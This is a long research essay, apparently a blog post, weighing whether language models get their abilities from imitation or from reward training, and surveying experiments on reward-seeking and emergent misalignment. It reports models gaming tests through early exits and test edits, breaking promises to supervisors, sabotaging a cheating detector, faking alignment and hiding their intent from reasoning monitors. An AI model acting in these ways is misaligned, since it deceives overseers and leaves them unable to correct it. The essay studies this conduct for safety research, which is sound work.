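In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation. If he is right, their decent conduct is weak evidence of how a later agent that gets its abilities from reward would behave, because reward training has not yet had much chance to change them. But if they already get much of their ability from reward training, their conduct is direct evidence of what such training does.

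Suppose someone considers the favourable and unfavourable forecasts equally likely, then watches a model behave decently for a year. If reward has contributed almost nothing, the chance of decent behaviour is, say, 95 percent under both forecasts, so the odds stay even. If reward has contributed a lot, the chance is still 95 percent under the favourable forecast but perhaps only 30 percent under the unfavourable one, mostly because ruthless agents might behave decently if they expect an audit. The probability of the favourable forecast then rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30), or 76 percent.

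Byrnes supports his claim with three studies from 2025. One of his readers objected that reward makes up a growing part of training, so results from that year may not stay relevant for long.

### How pass@k works

Two of the three studies use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

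A model that has a 2 percent chance of solving a problem in one try has an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. If its chance per try is one in a million, 100 tries give it only about a 0.01 percent chance. Reward training that raises the chance per try from 2 percent to 90 percent helps a lot if the user asks only once. A user who could ask 100 times and check every answer would do nearly as well with the pretrained model.

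Reward training can also make a model more likely to solve a problem in one try but less likely to solve it within 100. Suppose the pretrained model has a 5 percent chance per try of solving each of two problems, and training raises the chance to 90 percent on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. The average success rate for one try rises from 5 to 45 percent. With 100 tries, however, the pretrained model has a 99 percent chance of solving each problem at least once, while the trained model can solve only the first.

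### The studies behind Byrnes's claim

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested open models of 7 to 32 billion weights on mathematics, programming and problems with images, before and after reward training. The trained models solved more problems when given one try at each, but the original models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9 percent more of the problems at 128 tries. In a separate training run, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

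Lucky guesses can inflate results at large k. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of 25 such problems from a school-level set, the original model reasoned correctly at least once on 24 and the trained model on 23. Results were similar in programming, where lucky guesses are less likely to succeed because the code must pass a set of tests.

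They also added a light KL penalty. Single-try accuracy stayed about the same, but the model solved far fewer problems within 128 tries than it did without the penalty. So the penalty did not preserve the range of problems the original model could solve.

The pattern also appears in a newer model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reward training raised Qwen3-14B's single-try accuracy by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share of problems the model solved within 64 tries from 66.7 to 63.3 percent.

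If reward training mostly makes a model favour answers it already found likely, a method without rewards should have much the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, so that an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Without any information about which answers are correct, their program drafts an answer, rewrites it from a random point, and uses the model's own probabilities to decide whether to keep the rewrite.

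On 500 competition problems, this sampling method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6 to 74.8 percent. Reward training raised it to 78.5 percent, so sampling alone achieved 87 percent of the gain, but it required generating nearly nine times as much text per answer. On programming problems, sampling scored 57.3 percent and the reward-trained model scored 53.7 percent, though that model's reward training had used only mathematics.

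Sampling whole answers also gives the model a kind of foresight. Suppose an answer can start with word A, which leads to a single continuation with an overall probability of 0.4, or word B, which leads to three continuations with 0.2 each. Word B is originally more likely, with a total probability of 0.6, but squaring the probabilities of the complete texts gives A a weight of 0.16 and B only 0.12. An imitator can therefore choose a first step for where it leads without any reward training, but it favors steps that lead to likely texts, which need not be useful results.

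In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences in trained models' reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each kind, they found a vector (a list of numbers) that pushes the pretrained model towards that kind of reasoning when added to its internal activity. They then had the pretrained model write the answers. Whenever the two models disagreed about the next token, the trained model's internal activity determined which vector to add.

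In four pairs of models that differed only by reward training, steering just 5 to 12 percent of the tokens closed about 76 percent of the gap in accuracy. In four pairs where the second model had learned by copying a stronger model's reasoning, steering closed only 11 percent. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward training mainly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, whereas copying can teach it new ones.

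The 76 percent average includes easy problems. For the largest reward-trained model, the method closed 94 percent of the gap on school-level problems but only 49 percent on a harder set. The method also took its timing from the trained model throughout, and the researchers had fitted the vectors to that model's output. For QwQ-32B, which was trained first on demonstrations and then with reward, the method closed only about 20 percent of the gap.

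Learning when to use an existing ability can still matter a great deal for safety. The battery agent's pretrained model could already write a convincing fake safety report, so reward training would only have to teach it when to send one.

An ability that a model gets by imitation may have come from another model's reward training rather than from people. The student models in the copying experiments imitated DeepSeek-R1, which had itself learned to reason through reward training. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning could solve problems it could not solve before.

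### How reward training can add new abilities

Reward training commonly has a model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / spread of rewards

Engineers add a tiny number to the spread to avoid dividing by zero when every attempt gets the same reward. If every attempt fails, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A pass-or-fail reward therefore cannot reinforce something the model never manages by chance. Rare successes are also easy to miss, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will have a success in only 1.6 percent of groups of 16. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this helps explain why ordinary reward training seldom gets a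 model past its original limits.

Developers can get round this by giving credit for partial success. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles based on a 2010 online game about factories that sort robots. They invented both the puzzles and the programming language for solving them, so the model could not have seen either in pretraining. Qwen3-4B solved none of the test puzzles in 128 tries, and pass-or-fail training from that point made no progress. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of tests its program passed, which gave it something to learn from but still produced almost no complete solutions. After they switched back to a pass-or-fail reward, the model's success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more training steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent.

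This is hard to describe as making a model more reliable at something it could already do. The original model's chance of finding a solution may have been above zero, since a one-in-a-million chance would almost certainly not show up in a test of that size. But a user of that model had no practical way to get a solution.

In related tests, reward-trained models could handle harder versions of familiar problems and new combinations of skills, though less well as the problems became more complex. They did worst when a problem needed a different kind of solution from those they had practised.

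Cai and colleagues used a teacher instead. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 tries, gave the model worked solutions to 20 of them, and then trained it by reward. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points compared with the original models. With ordinary reward training, it fell by 0.5 points. Imitation supplied the first examples of the new methods, and reward training then made those methods reliable.

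Reward may also add more when an agent works in several steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions by searching a set of documents. To name the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model had to find the director first and then search again. They gave each version of the model 64 tries at each of 100 such questions. Reward training raised the number of questions the model could solve from 77 to 81, with five gained and one lost. Training on expert demonstrations for the same practice problems lowered the number to 73.

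The gain from reward training is small enough to be due to chance. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22 percent of the time. The same model also gained three mathematics problems and lost three others, although its training included no mathematics. The comparison with training on demonstrations is more convincing. The reward-trained model solved nine questions that the model trained to copy experts did not, while the reverse was true of one question. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time.

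| Study | Training | Tries per problem | Change in share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, largest model, one benchmark | Reward for correct answers | 128 | About −9 points |
| *What Broke & Why* | Reward for correct answers | 64 | −3.4 points |
| Cai and colleagues, ordinary training | Reward for correct answers | 256 | −0.5 points |
| Zhai and colleagues, chained questions | Reward for correct answers, with up to five rounds of search | 64 | +4 points |
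| Cai and colleagues, with a teacher | A few worked solutions, then reward | 256 | +9.8 points |
| Sun and colleagues | Partial credit, then reward for full solutions | 128 | +100 points |

Longer reward training may also help. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier project, ProRL, in which it improved a model on puzzles that the original model did poorly on. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model with enough reward training would eventually beat the original no matter how many tries both were given.

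A test with a large k is also less informative on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, far fewer than the battery agent's year of work, and the pretrained model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, so 1,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If reward training raises the success rate at each step to 97 percent, the agent completes the task 54 percent of the time. Someone looking at single steps would say that reward had only made the model more reliable, but the company using the agent would see a new ability.

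### The mathematical discoveries of 2026

The models in these experiments have at most 32 billion weights, and most of the problems already had known answers. AI systems have since solved problems that no person had solved. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

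By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to check and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

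Both discoveries required an exceptional search and settled questions that mathematicians had already stated in existing terms. Tao's remark suggests that something guided the search for the Jacobian counterexample well. But a short counterexample can be new without introducing a new field of ideas.

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture, tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

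The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several proof-checkers the next day. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

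Alpöge's account of two ideas working together suggests that the proof combines existing mathematics in a powerful way, but it may also contain new concepts. The proof had no readable version when it appeared. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians may need years to find out whether those pages contain ideas worth naming and teaching.

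These results don't show which stage of training produced the ability. Mathematics suits reward training unusually well because a proof-checker can grade any number of attempts and is very hard to fool. But a checker can also help a model that has had no reward training. If such a model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a correct proof on each try, a million independent tries will produce at least one correct proof 63 percent of the time, and the checker will find it. The attempts come from imitation, but the checker selects among them by result, so under Byrnes's division between imitation and consequentialism, some of the credit would go to consequentialism even though reward never changed the model's weights.

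### What remains of Byrnes's claims

These results weaken Byrnes's claim that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation. The 2025 studies support the claim fairly well for small open models after ordinary reward training. But a model can gain new abilities from reward when given partial credit or a few examples to start from, and companies can provide both. The studies do not establish the claim for the leading models of late 2026. The objection from Byrnes's reader about the growing share of reward training looks stronger than it did in February.

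Models have contributed to original work on problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Byrnes observed in March 2026 that models get confused by very original work and fall back on familiar ideas, but that no longer holds in general.

The discoveries also challenge Byrnes's view that only full-scale consequentialism can take a system far beyond human knowledge. If imitation produced the Riemann proof, imitation can take a system further than he suggested. If reward training or selection by results produced it, some of today's language models already get important abilities from optimising outcomes, and their conduct is better evidence about such systems than he allowed. Byrnes could reasonably reply that the proof was one large step from existing mathematics and that a mathematician chose the direction. But this would put the limit he describes well beyond what many people would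 have expected at the start of the year.

His claim about open-ended learning has not been refuted, because no model has spent centuries in a sealed box inventing one field after another without human help. The Riemann proof does not settle his prediction about a network that has never seen linear algebra, because Claude had learned from a vast amount of existing mathematics. A model would provide evidence against that prediction if it invented a body of new, interdependent concepts and then built on them with its weights frozen.

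The discoveries also do not test his claim that consequentialism leads to ruthlessness, because a correct proof is not evidence of how its author would treat people who got in the way.

The evidence about abilities helps in deciding which conduct to watch. The effects of reward are clearest in a model's behaviour on tasks it learned mainly through reward training, such as programming or searching for proofs. Its good manners in ordinary conversation may come mainly from human text. After the battery agent has trained for months on cycle counts, how it treats the rig's software would be better evidence of reward's effects than how politely it writes to suppliers.

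## Experiments on which goals survive reward training

As long as honesty scores well, an honest battery agent behaves like one that is honest only because it expects an audit. To tell them apart, researchers have to create situations where an agent's character and its reward would lead to different actions, and see which one it follows. They can also change either the character or the reward during training and compare the resulting agents.

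### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far, by a team from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. The team reasoned that changing a model's beliefs about its grader should change its behaviour if it aims to please the grader, but not if it aims to do what its developers intend.

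Stating the grader's preference in a prompt does not work well, because capable models often recognise the statement as a test. One model chose what users wanted and wrote that it did so because graders would reward that choice. The researchers therefore used training to instil beliefs about what the grader prefers. They generated thousands of documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, that described a world where the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. They then trained the model to predict this text, as in pretraining. The documents described what each party rewards but left out how AI models respond to it, because the model might simply have imitated the models it read about.

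One belief on its own would prove little. A model that learns that graders like a certain style of code, and starts using it, may be assuming that users like it too. So the researchers trained two copies of each model. In the first, the grader G prefers a feature f and the developer D prefers its opposite, ¬f. In the second, they swapped the preferences. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account of the work, defines

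grader gap = (rate of f when G prefers f and D prefers ¬f) − (rate of f when G prefers ¬f and D prefers f)

The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties, positive for one that sides with the grader, and negative for one that sides with the developer.

The researchers measured this in four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at successive points in one long run of reward training. They started with matters of taste, such as whether code uses single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early versions to the late ones, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the researchers set two of those other parties against each other, so the late versions had not just become better at absorbing documents about authority. However,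 of the four evaluations the team studied most closely, two showed a clear rise and two gave mixed results.

### A promise to a supervisor

In a second experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its coding task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership wants the task finished.

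| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Switching the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model would suffer for refusing to falsify regulatory reports. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking case, the late version noted that leadership treats any lie as a failure, then reasoned that graders usually check whether the tests pass. It made the promise and broke it.

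The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Reward training had therefore made its honesty depend on the grader, without giving it a general preference for lying. That dependence is a problem because graders can miss dishonesty. The battery agent's grader, for example, counts charging cycles and would not detect a safety report faked to get more time on the rigs. The late version also broke the promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it had read any of the documents, so the team did not have to teach it to put the task first.

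This run of o3 left out safety training, in which developers normally train a model to be honest and follow their rules. After pretraining, nothing countered the effect of reward on the model's character. The results therefore show what this kind of reward training does by itself, not how the o3 that OpenAI released behaves. They are more relevant to an agent that keeps learning from its job scores after release, because its owner may not provide any character training to counter the effect of those scores.

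Later safety training might not reverse the change. If developers train a reward-seeking model against some misbehaviour, it may learn only that graders check for that misbehaviour. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* discusses o3 at the end of the run. Its author thinks the biggest question is how much later training undid the tendency and how much it only masked it, and judges that it was "definitely not completely undone". Some readers found the o3 results less worrying because they thought the model only wanted a good score on the task in front of it. The author replies that nobody can tell what it wanted. Højmark and colleagues accept the same limit on their own measure, which gives the same result for a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Only the second would have a reason to wait until graders no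 longer mattered.

The team checked the measure on models whose aims they already knew. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which of three models had learned to please users, which the grader, and which OpenAI's leadership. They also tried it on two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. Learning to cheat had raised the average grader gap of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, from 33 to 86 points, and that of Kimi K2.5 from 2 to 15. None of the documents mentioned the ways these models cheated, so learning one kind of cheating seems to have made them more inclined to please graders in general.

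### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, examines what else a model learns when reward training teaches it to cheat. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or through added training documents. One trick was to make a program exit early with a code that counts as a pass. They then gave the model reward training on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that could be passed with these tricks.

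The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with malicious characters and pretended to share its developers' aims, none of which had been rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help build a detector for cheating, it tried to weaken the detector in 12 percent of attempts. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad conduct makes a model behave badly in general. The insecure-code experiments described earlier are another case.

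Safety training on ordinary chat prompts then made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A battery agent with the same training history would write considerate emails but could not be trusted to operate the rigs.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced part of the effect with open models, including a 7-billion-weight Olmo model. Models that learned about the cheats from their prompts gave the worst examples of misconduct, but some that learned about them from documents misbehaved more often overall. Misconduct beyond the cheating itself was also more common in runs where the model reasoned about the cheat than in runs where a penalty led it to cheat without reasoning about it.

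MacDiarmid's team changed one line of the training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent.

### Why permission helps

The persona selection model predicts this result, because it treats each rewarded response as evidence about what sort of character would give it. Suppose that the pretrained model starts by giving a 1 percent chance to a malicious character and 99 percent to a decent one. If the prompt says nothing about cheating, the malicious character cheats 80 percent of the time and the decent one 1 percent. After a single rewarded cheat, the chance that the character is malicious becomes

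(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 45 percent

and after a second it is above 98 percent. Now suppose that the prompt permits cheating, so that the decent character does it 80 percent of the time and the malicious one 90 percent. One cheat then raises the chance of malice only from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent. The reward and the cheating are the same in both cases, but the model draws a different conclusion about who is cheating.

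*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes a related mechanism, in which reward can strengthen only the motives a model acts on during training. A model with permission to cheat can do so to follow instructions, and reward then strengthens that motive along with the cheating. Without permission, most of the available motives for cheating are worse.

Reward-seeking can also explain much of this. If the prompt forbids cheating or doesn't mention it, a model that cheats learns that what the grader rewards differs from what its developers want, and it learns to follow the grader. If the prompt allows cheating, the model can cheat for reward without going against its instructions, so training gives it no reason to start ignoring them. Højmark and colleagues explain inoculation prompting in roughly these terms. A reward-seeker would also have reason to sabotage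 the detector, since a working detector would lower its score later.

Malice for its own sake is harder to explain this way, because a model that cares only about its score gains nothing by reasoning about harming people when no grader would reward that reasoning. The persona account predicts such remarks, because people in fiction who cheat and lie often hold other unpleasant views. The model learned what people who cheat are like from human writing, and training made it more like them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that human text still shapes goals under reward training than that it keeps those goals decent.

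Inoculation prompting also has limits that matter for an agent that keeps learning. Anthropic reports that it is hard to predict which prompts will work, and that in some cases more passes through the training data weaken the effect. Højmark's team cites 2026 work by Dubiński and colleagues in which common remedies did not remove emergent misalignment but made it appear only with particular cues. The battery company could also permit only the cheats it knew about, and by October its agent may have found some that no chemist has thought of.

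### When written reasoning stops mentioning cheating

A model's written reasoning can become a misleading guide to its goals, as Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). During reward training on coding tasks, their model often wrote in its reasoning that it meant to cheat. When the researchers penalised it for such thoughts, these statements largely disappeared, but the model kept cheating and hid its intent. A supervisor who counted only the admissions would have thought the model's character was improving quickly. The researchers advised developers against strongly optimising what a model writes in its reasoning.

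Even without such a penalty, the written reasoning is incomplete. In the o3 study's tests for reward-seeking, the models mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but aimed their final action at it in 39 to 42 percent. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, where a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. Claude Fable 5's unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so it had been using that representation to score well.

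Penalising the cheating itself can cause similar trouble if a monitor has to detect it first. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that such penalties can teach a model to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. They propose confining what the model learns from cheating to a separate set of weights. When the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only those weights, which the developers delete at the end. In tests with small models and simple monitors, this prevented cheating while the models still learned the task. It also removed some cheats that the monitor could not detect.

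The method requires training to end so that developers can remove the extra weights. An agent that retrains every night never finishes training, although its owner could perhaps delete the extra weights each morning.

### Why varied training can favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij wrote the Apollo Research paper with six co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

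*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a simpler piece of the same idea, borrowed from evolutionary biology. For a small training step of size η, the Price equation gives roughly

change in how common a trait is = η × covariance of the trait with reward

If a share p of the model's attempts show the trait, and those attempts earn D more reward on average than the others, the covariance between trait and reward is p(1 − p)D. With D = 0.2, it is 0.05 when half the attempts show the trait and about 0.002 when one in a hundred do. It is zero when none do, so a trait that never appears cannot spread, even if it would have gone closely with reward. The grader need not reward the trait itself. In the experiments, the reward depended on the quality of an action, and the researchers varied how common the trait was among high-quality actions. The equation tracked the trait's rise and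 fall very well in small language models.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reward training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent can succeed in each training environment either by using a habit that works only there, such as copying a familiar template, or by working out what the grader rewards and producing it. Each habit starts with a weight of 1 and thinking about the grader starts with 0.001, so the habit is at first 1,000 times as likely. Training runs for 20 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every approach that works in that round's environment.

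| Environments | Rounds in each | Final weight of each local habit | Final weight of thinking about the grader | Share of attempts that think about the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,049 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,049 | 51% |
| 4 | 5 | 32 | 1,049 | 97% |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 1,049 | 99.6% |

Every round reinforces thinking about the grader, but only rounds in a habit's own environment reinforce that habit. The example assumes that lessons about graders carry over perfectly between environments and that habits don't carry over at all, though real training is less clear-cut. The toy model in *Physics of RL* shows a similar effect, in which enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it starts out very unlikely.

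Honest work is also a general strategy. An agent that tries to do what its developers want will succeed in every environment whose grader rewards what they want. Suppose honesty starts with 100 times the weight of reward-seeking. When the grader is sound, both weights double and the ratio between them doesn't change. When only a cheat scores, reward-seeking doubles and honesty does not. Seven such rounds put reward-seeking ahead, because 2⁷ is 128, however many sound rounds come in between. Seven rounds are 35 percent of a run of 20 but only 0.07 percent of a run of 10,000. In this simple model, the variety of environments determines whether general strategies beat local habits, and the number of flawed rounds determines which general strategy wins. Developers who greatly extend reward training would therefore need a far smaller share of flawed tasks to keep the agent's character the same.

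That may be too pessimistic, because a good start can also be self-reinforcing. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers two ways of completing a task that earn the same reward, and finds that training can exaggerate whichever one the model preferred at the start. In the standard method for such simple models, the push that training gives to a behaviour is proportional to

probability of the behaviour × (its reward − average reward)

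Suppose an agent succeeds honestly in 45 percent of attempts, succeeds dishonestly in 5 percent and fails in the rest. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.5, so training pushes the agent towards honest success with a strength of 0.225 and towards dishonest success with a strength of 0.025. The push towards honest success is nine times as strong because the agent tries it more often. The retraining process that Ferbach and colleagues analysed would instead keep the two in their original proportion. Either way, the agent's starting character matters most where the grader rewards both kinds of behaviour equally, and reward training could also strengthen any bad habits the agent starts with.

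### Whether earlier training changes the outcome

The inoculation experiment partly tests this. Two sets of models cheated at about the same rate for the same rewards, but one set became much worse in general, so the reward alone did not determine how the models turned out. However, the researchers changed the prompt during reward training, whereas the favourable forecast assumes that a model's character before that training makes the difference.

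The 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues cite, changed the pretraining text. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 percent, while adding documents about misaligned AI raised it. The effects weakened after the later stages of training but did not vanish, which suggests that pretraining can have lasting effects. But those later stages were very different from months of reward for a single score, which a hybrid agent's character would have to withstand.

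Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, study the order of training more systematically. They trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of one or more tasks, then observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features were an important influence on the agents' behavior there. The cycle count is the most salient feature of the battery agent's work, so its developers would want honesty to be at least as prominent in its earlier training.

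Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports stronger signs that earlier training has a lasting influence, this time in a production model. Most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining together with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from demonstrations of good answers. Other stages, including reward training, seemed to contribute little. The result surprised the team, which warned that it might not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

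Changing the reward tasks may also help. After investigating a cybersecurity test in which its models misbehaved, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had become less common across successive production models. It suspects that better reward tasks and alignment training caused the decline, but it could not identify a single root cause of the misconduct. Its checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe.

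None of these studies isolates the effect of character training. A cleaner experiment would give character training to only one of two copies of a model, put both through the same long reward training with the same flawed graders, and compare how they respond to a temptation new to both.

### Where the results agree and where they conflict

The experiments consistently show that reward training can change a model's goals as well as its skills, and that the effect depends heavily on which tasks developers reward. Teaching models to cheat made the Redwood models more responsive to graders and Anthropic's more malicious. The experiments also show that good behavior in ordinary tests is weak evidence of good goals. Anthropic's cheating model behaved well in chat after safety training, and the late o3 kept its promise nine times out of ten when it believed its grader valued honesty.

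The experiments conflict on whether ordinary reward training for abilities is enough to produce a reward-seeker. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reward training, and did not find the effect. One possible reason is that Olmo 3 had less reward training than o3, or cleaner tasks. Another is that its developers had first trained it on demonstrations and on people's preferences between answers, which may have given it a character that survived the reward training. The method is also delicate. Højmark and colleagues had to refine their documents many times, and they warned that finding no effect in a new model might only mean that the documents had not worked.

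Reward training did make Olmo more likely to write that it was being tested, according to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*. The model wrote this about 1 percent of the time during pretraining. Training on demonstrations raised the rate substantially, training on preferences brought it back down, and reward training raised it again. In the next version, three more weeks of reward training roughly doubled the rate. Noticing tests is one of the abilities a model would need to please whoever grades them, though a model that notices tests is not necessarily trying to do that. Earlier work on open models found that such awareness makes them look safer in tests than they are.

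The failures also differ, and would need different remedies. Late o3 behaved honestly as readily as it deceived, depending on which its grader rewarded, as one would expect of a reward-seeker. Anthropic's model did harm that no grader had rewarded, which looks more like a bad character learned from human text. Better graders would make a pure reward-seeker behave better for as long as it believed it was being graded, but a model with a malicious character might go on doing harm even after its developers had fixed every task.

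## Experiments with agents that keep learning

The models in the experiments on reward training stopped changing when their training ended. A hybrid agent that learns on the job keeps changing, so its owner also needs to know whether it will still behave decently after months of work. The answer may depend on where the agent stores what it learns. If the battery agent picks up a bad habit from its notes, the company can delete them. Nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a habit from the weights, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) compares to brain surgery.

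### Drift through notes and memory

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested changes to memory and changes to weights separately. One of their agents, running on the large open coding model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through three rounds of software problems and summarised the strategies that had helped. Before these rounds, it refused 99.4 percent of a set of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context window, it refused 54.4 percent, and the share of requests it carried out rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. It neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter.

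The weights were the same throughout, so the model had not lost its ability to refuse. Perhaps the coding advice made harmful requests look like more of the same work. The researchers compared the agent with a version of itself that had no memory. Another comparison using neutral text of the same length would show whether the strategies reduced refusals or whether any long context would have. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised refusals to 66.9 percent.

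Shao and colleagues also studied notes that record which actions earned good ratings. They wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and followed each with a request where repeating the successful action would be wrong. In one case, a medical agent whose soothing replies had earned good ratings told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the old action in more than 60 percent of cases. Without the histories, no model did. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the experiment shows how models respond to a misleading record, but not how often agents would build one themselves.

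In a longer simulation, a customer service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its conduct stayed steady until round 60 and then collapsed. The logs showed that shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. A single query moves the test score by ten points, but the logs make chance an unlikely explanation. An owner could also use them to find the entry that would have to be deleted.

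An agent can also draw a bad lesson from honest success. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, gave agents maths problems that they could solve by reasoning alone, at a cost of 0.2 points, or with a coding tool, at a cost of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth its extra cost if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than

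0.5 / 1.2 = 42 percentage points on an easy problem

0.5 / 5 = 10 percentage points on a hard problem

The agents worked on easy problems, with each choice and its reward added to their prompt, and then faced hard ones.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, no history | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy, no history | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
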